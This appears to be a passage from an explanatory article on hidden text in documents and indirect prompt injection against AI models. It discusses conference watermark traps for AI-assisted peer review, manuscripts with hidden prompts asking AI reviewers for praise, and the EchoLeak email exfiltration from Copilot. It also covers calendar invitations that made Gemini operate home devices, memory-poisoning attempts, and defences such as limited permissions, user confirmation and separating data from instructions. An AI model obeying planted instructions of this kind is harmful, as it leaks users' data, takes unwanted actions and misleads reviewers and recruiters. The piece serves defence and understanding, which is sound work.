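Hidden text can also reveal that someone used an AI assistant when the rules forbade it. In 2026, the ICML conference added a watermark to its reviewers' PDFs that models could read but people could not see, according to *AI's latest casualty peer review and how to prevent more*, a post on the forum LessWrong. ICML detected 506 reviewers who had used language models against its rules, including 51 who had done so in more than half of their reviews.

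ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of all submissions, according to the conference's own statement, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). The papers were linked to 398 reviewers who had violated the policies. All were reciprocal reviewers, who review other papers in return for the chance to submit their own.

NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, also hid prompts in papers that year, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Sören Auer, a computer scientist assigned eight of the papers, objected that traps based on an assumption of bad faith damage the trust reviewing depends on. The organisers declined to discuss the prompts in detail because that would make them less effective.

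Some authors have used the same justification for their own hidden text. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* reports that one 2025 preprint author planned to withdraw a paper, while another defended the hidden prompt as a legitimate test of reviewers. Zhicheng Lin, who analysed the 18 preprints, rejected this defence. As Search Engine Journal summarises his argument, someone setting a real trap would tell the AI not to review the paper, whereas these authors asked it for praise. His argument seems right, because a trap only has to make AI use recognisable.

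The hidden-text traps that conferences set for reviewers who use AI miss some of them. Collu and colleagues' attempt to make models leave unusual characters in their reviews worked 78 per cent of the time on GPT-4o and 63 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the *Scientometrics* study, a similar watermark worked 94 per cent of the time on ChatGPT and 88 per cent on Gemini. The traps would not catch a reviewer whose assistant reads only page images. The interests of conferences and ordinary users also conflict, because a provider that kept hidden text away from its models would protect ordinary users but disable the conferences' traps.

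A teacher could use a problem like Howard's in the same way, since a student who answers a question that isn't visible on the page has probably used software to read the file. But that software could be a screen reader, which can read hidden text aloud, so a blind student could hear the sixth problem and solve it honestly. The same applies to blind reviewers, so a response to hidden text should prompt an inquiry but isn't proof of misconduct.

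### What resistance figures leave out

Resistance to injected commands varies widely among newer models. In *Render Before Reading*, text-based attacks compromised between 14 and 100 per cent of banking tasks, depending on the model.

However, the models received those attacks as ordinary text, not as hidden content in a PDF, so the figures don't include the effect of a provider's PDF conversion. They also cover only attempts to make the model do something. Even if a provider reduced its figure to zero, its assistant could still report an invoice total of £4,180 when the page shows £1,480.

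### Limiting what the model may do

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review*, Torrielli uses the term "contextual blindness" for a model's failure to separate the document it is judging from the instructions for judging it. As long as models have this weakness, developers can reduce the damage by limiting what a deceived model can do.

One way to limit the harm from hidden instructions is to give the model few permissions. In 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to an organisation's data. According to Lrytas, an attacker only had to send an email containing a suitable instruction. When Copilot later used the email as a source, the instruction could make it find internal data and send them to an outside server. If Copilot had been unable to contact outside servers, it could not have sent the data, even if the model had followed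 the instruction.

A second limit is *confirmation*, where the assistant asks the user before it acts. In August 2025, researchers put hidden instructions in calendar invitations and made Gemini open windows and turn on a boiler in a real apartment. Search Engine Journal reports that Google introduced several defences, including confirmation for sensitive actions, before the researchers published. A user who asked for a summary of the day's meetings will be suspicious if the assistant asks to open the windows, but would have no such reason to suspect a request to approve a plausible payment to a known supplier.

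Assistants should also ask for confirmation before actions that look harmless, such as saving something to memory. Microsoft found 50 attempts by 31 companies to make assistants remember them as trusted sources, according to Search Engine Journal. These came from buttons on web pages, but an instruction in a PDF could attempt the same and influence later conversations about unrelated files.

The third limit is to *separate data from instructions*. In one design, a model plans the work from the user's request without receiving the document, so a command in the invoice can't change the plan. A second model, which has no tools, reads the document and returns only the supplier, due date and total. Ordinary code checks that the total is a number and passes it on. But £4,180 still passes every step, because it is a valid number.

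These limits protect against harmful actions but not against wrong summaries. A chatbot with no tools can still write a glowing review of a bad paper or credit an applicant with skills that appear nowhere on the page. Human approval may not help either. If a recruiter reads only the 20 highest-ranked of 500 résumés, and hidden text in other résumés pushes an honest applicant down to 21st place, the recruiter never considers that applicant.
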